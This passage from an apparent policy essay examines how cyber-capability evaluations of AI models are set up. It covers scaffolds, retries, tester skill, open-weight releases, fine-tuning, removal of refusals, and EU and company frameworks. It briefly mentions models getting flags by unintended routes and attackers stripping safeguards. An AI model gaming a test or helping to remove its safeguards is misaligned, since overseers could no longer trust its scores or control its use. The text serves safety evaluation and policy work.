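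A plateau can also be misleading, because it applies only to one combination of model, scaffold and method. An evaluator who stopped when CyberEvolver's starting agent levelled off would have missed the successes that came from revising its scaffold.

The third objection is that a determined tester may end up measuring their own skill instead of the model's. Incalmo owed much of its gain to its programmers' skill. If evaluators build a similar toolkit for a threshold test, a high score may show what experts can do with almost any model. OpenAI's supervised tests avoided this by forbidding the experts to contribute ideas. That makes the result easier to attribute to the model, but it leaves out a skilled attacker who has Astra.

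Evaluators can partly separate the new model's contribution from the toolkit's by running the same toolkit with an older model that attackers already have. The difference in scores is an estimate of what the new model adds. A published toolkit should still count in full toward the threshold, because attackers can use it without the skill needed to build it.

A more practical rule is to choose an attacker and test up to what that attacker could spend, with a margin for later improvements. The EU code's requirement to match potential attackers is consistent with this rule, and the AI Security Institute experiments with prompts, scaffolds and tools partly to model different threat actors. A sample framework from METR (2025) also includes safety margins. Evaluators can extrapolate the curve beyond what they can afford to test, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many tries gpt-oss would need.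 Such estimates can be badly wrong if repeated runs have the same blind spots or if a new scaffold changes the shape of the curve.

Publishing the whole curve would help whichever rule evaluators adopt, because readers who expect a richer or more patient attacker could choose a different point on it. OpenAI already publishes such a curve for the updated ExploitGym, showing success against the number of output tokens. A judging agent also checks that the model exploited the intended flaw, so flags obtained in other ways are less likely to raise the score. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reports results for one run and for four, and counts the tokens from all four.

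### Models that other people can change

A test of a hosted model has to remain valid only until the next test. If somebody publishes a better scaffold in the meantime, the company can tighten monitoring or restrict access. It can't do either after publishing the weights, so a test for an open-weight release has to allow for future scaffolds, unlimited retries, fine-tuning and the removal of refusals, all at once and before anyone has seen how the model will be used.

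OpenAI's framework reflects part of this difference. Under it, releasing an existing model's weights is a reason to assess the model again, and testers should fine-tune any model whose weights the company will publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a release can let others remove a model's safeguards. It can still approve releasing a model that has reached a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Its framework doesn't name fine-tuning as part of the test.

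A new model gives attackers little if a stronger open-weight model is already available, and Google takes this into account when it judges how much risk a release adds. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer measures itself against the least careful competitor, overall protection can gradually fall.

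A company's framework binds only that company, so it does much less to limit the risk from models that others have modified. Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models that the company distils or fine-tunes from one below the High level ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. That is reasonable for routine changes, but an outsider who trains a model for hacking intends to increase its ability and has no duty to report the change to OpenAI.

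The EU code asks providers to recognise the importance of cooperating with "downstream modifiers", the people and firms that alter a model after release. A provider could cooperate with a business partner, but the publisher of an open-weight model often does not know who has downloaded it. The safety chapter applies to providers of models, not to developers of AI systems, so it does not cover someone who only writes a scaffold. The model's provider should still consider the software and computing power that others can foreseeably add.

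Few modifiers would themselves meet the chapter's conditions. The chairs who drafted the chapter expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their note on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and fine-tuning for hacking adds almost nothing to a model's total. For example, training a 32-billion-parameter model once through 486 successful runs, the number used in the CTF-Dojo study, would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations if each run contained 30,000 tokens, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a millionth of the threshold.
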